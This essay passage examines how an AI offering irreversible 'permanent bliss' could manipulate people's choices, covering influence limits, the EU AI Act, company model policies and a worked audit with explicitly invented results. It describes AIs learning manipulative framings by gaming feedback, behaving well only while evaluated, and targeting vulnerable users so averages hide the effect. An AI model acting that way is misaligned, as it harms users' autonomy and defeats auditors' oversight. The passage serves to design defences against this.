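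Carroll and colleagues make the same complaint about training an AI on people's final judgments, which they describe as "carte blanche" for influence. A person's later approval is good evidence that the AI acted well only if the AI's action left them able to disapprove. For example, a student who resented compulsory piano lessons and is grateful at thirty could have gone on resenting them, so the gratitude can count as evidence that the lessons were good.

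Kanwal and Tran mention that a version of their constraint could require approval over a period of time instead of only at the end. For bliss, the useful period is before the procedure. The AI could wait a month after the neighbour says yes, then ask whether he still endorses the decision and whether the AI told him everything he wanted to know. It should also put the second question to people who refused. Both groups' answers about the conversation are better evidence than anything people say while in bliss, because both groups can still be dissatisfied.

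The limit on influence can also miss the effect of random framing. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's average preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. They cap the distance between the two at each step and in total over time. Suppose the neighbour's wish for bliss would be 50 out of 100 without the AI, and the AI randomly picks a frame that moves it to either 70 or 30. The average is still 50, so the measured influence is zero, although either frame would have moved him by 20 points. Anyone who uses random frames would have to measure the distance for each frame separately.

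Kanwal and Tran do not specify how strict any limit should be. They present the five constraints as one reasonable set among others, and accept that minimal intervention is a bad baseline for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. A hedonist could say the same of preferences that come from misery. Developers still have to make these judgments, though the framework requires them to do so openly.

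### Taking the frame away from the AI

Kanwal and Tran's model also separates what the AI does, which it learns, from how it presents information and asks questions, which designers and institutions determine. If a developer applied this separation strictly to bliss, the AI would have to present the offer in words that somebody else had written, so it could not learn from experience that "an end to suffering" wins more acceptances than a plain description.

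The people who write the script may also want a particular answer. A company might earn money from every procedure, and a government might save on pensions and hospitals if people in bliss needed less care. Sunstein and Thaler expect competition to restrain a cafeteria, since customers who dislike the food will eat elsewhere. Competition would not restrain the script's writers in this way, because people in permanent bliss would not go elsewhere. A single script also gives everyone who hears it the same slant, if it has one, whereas different presenters might make different mistakes.

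A script also can't cover a whole conversation. If the woman asks what would happen to her children, the AI has to choose which facts to tell her. Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of an AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it supplies, so scripting only the first paragraph would achieve little.

A body that gains nothing from whether people accept or refuse could write several scripts, with both hedonists and their critics taking part, and the AI could assign one to each person at random. The AI could answer questions from an agreed list of facts and admit when the list doesn't cover a question. The conversation would be duller, but the AI would have much less room to persuade.

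### What the law and the companies forbid

Lawmakers in the European Union have already limited how AI systems may influence people. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". In the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, officials divide the article into four conditions, all of which must hold. An AI that matched each person to the description most likely to win a yes would fare as follows:

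- **Someone must put the system on the market, put it into service or use it.** A company that offered bliss through an AI would meet this condition.
- **The system must use one of the three kinds of technique.** The Commission's examples include messages tailored to a person's data or vulnerabilities. No human has to intend the manipulation, and the Commission mentions that a system can learn it by gaming human feedback. A developer may escape if the manipulation is merely incidental and the developer has taken suitable precautions.
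- **The technique must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made.** For the Commission, an informed decision requires an understanding of the options, the risks and benefits of each, and the possible effects of the AI on one's own behaviour. A person who accepted only because of the matching would probably qualify.
- **The decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.** The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and treats lasting or irreversible harm as typically significant.

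The last condition is the hardest to apply to bliss, because the offer stipulates that the procedure is safe. Someone who never feels distress again has suffered no psychological harm in the ordinary sense. A court could count the loss of her work and friendships as harm, but it would then be siding with Nozick against the hedonist. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include one that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. A company convinced that bliss is good for people could argue that its own manipulation is also unlikely to cause significant harm.

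EU consumer law might fill some of this gap if a company sold the procedure. According to the European Commission, the directive on unfair commercial practices covers misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, including accurate information presented in a way that distorts the choice. The Commission plans to interpret the AI Act's prohibitions narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

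AI companies have made broader promises with no condition about harm. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) commits not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". It also instructs its models to default to inaction if two of the highest-level principles conflict. If relief from suffering and a person's freedom both counted as highest-level principles and conflicted, an AI following this instruction would leave the person in ordinary life, as Carroll and colleagues' criterion often does. The commitment doesn't define manipulation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

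Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models instructs Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test could catch an AI that planned to hide that the bliss is permanent. It is less likely to catch one that had come to favor a persuasive phrase during training, because the AI might sincerely regard the phrase as a fair description. Finding that kind of influence requires comparing what different people said after different presentations.

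### A worked audit

Suppose a company has built an AI to offer permanent bliss, and an independent auditor has to decide whether the offer's acceptance rate reflects what people want. The auditor recruits 4,000 people, and nobody enters bliss during the audit.

Before anyone answers, the auditor publishes two scripts with the same facts. One describes bliss that lasts "for the rest of your life", and the other says "until you die". In both, the bliss is irreversible and the person is asked for a yes or a no, with no default. A computer assigns each person a script at random and decides which life is mentioned first. It also assigns half the people to read the script alone and half to discuss it with the AI afterwards. This makes four groups of 1,000, and the auditor logs every conversation in full.

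Each person answers a factual question about whether anyone can undo the procedure, and then accepts or refuses. A month later, everyone reads the other script, without the AI, and answers again. The auditor has announced three requirements in advance. Acceptance must not differ by more than 5 percentage points between any two groups, at least 90% of the people who accepted must accept again, and at least 95% of each group must know that bliss is permanent.

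The table shows invented results for two systems, A and B.

| Group | A: accepted | A: accepted again | B: accepted | B: accepted again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rest of your life", script alone | 22% | 92% | 23% | 92% |
| "Until you die", script alone | 20% | 92% | 20% | 92% |
| "Rest of your life", with the AI | 23% | 92% | 46% | 48% |
| "Until you die", with the AI | 21% | 91% | 38% | 50% |

(The "accepted again" columns give the share of those who had accepted the first time.)

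System A passes. The largest gap between its groups is 3 points, and four groups of this size would typically differ by nearly that much by chance. Of the 860 people who accepted, 791 (92%) accepted again a month later. At least 96% of each group knew that bliss was permanent. The company could move those 791 people to the next stage, such as a structured discussion of what they would lose. The audit doesn't prove that their preference is settled, since some may have repeated an answer they remembered, and the auditor tested only a few frames.

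System B fails all three requirements. People who talked to the AI accepted about twice as often as those who read the script alone, and only about half of those who accepted did so again a month later. In one AI group, 81% of people knew that bliss was permanent, compared with 95% or more of those who read the script alone. The logs might show that the AI kept returning to the woman's worst memories and changed the subject when she asked about leaving. If the company had reported only its overall acceptance rate, B would have looked better than A (32% against 21.5%).

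A gap between the groups wouldn't always count against the AI. If the conversation corrected a common mistake, such as the belief that bliss means lying sedated in bed, acceptance could rise, knowledge would improve, and most people would probably accept again a month later. The auditor should then add the missing fact to both scripts, so that everyone learns it whether or not they talk to the AI, and repeat the audit.

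An AI might also behave well only while the auditor is watching. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns to recognise an evaluation and resumes its unwanted behaviour afterwards. The auditor should therefore keep assigning scripts at random and comparing the groups after the launch, as part of the ordinary service.

Averages can also hide effects on a small number of people, as when Williams and colleagues' model misbehaved only with the few simulated users who rewarded it. If 40 of the 2,000 people who talked to the AI (2%) were vulnerable in some way that it could detect, raising their acceptance rate from 20% to 90% would add only 28 acceptances. The overall rate would rise by 1.4 percentage points, which an auditor would attribute to chance. To detect the effect, the auditor would have to recruit several hundred people in severe distress and report their results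 separately.
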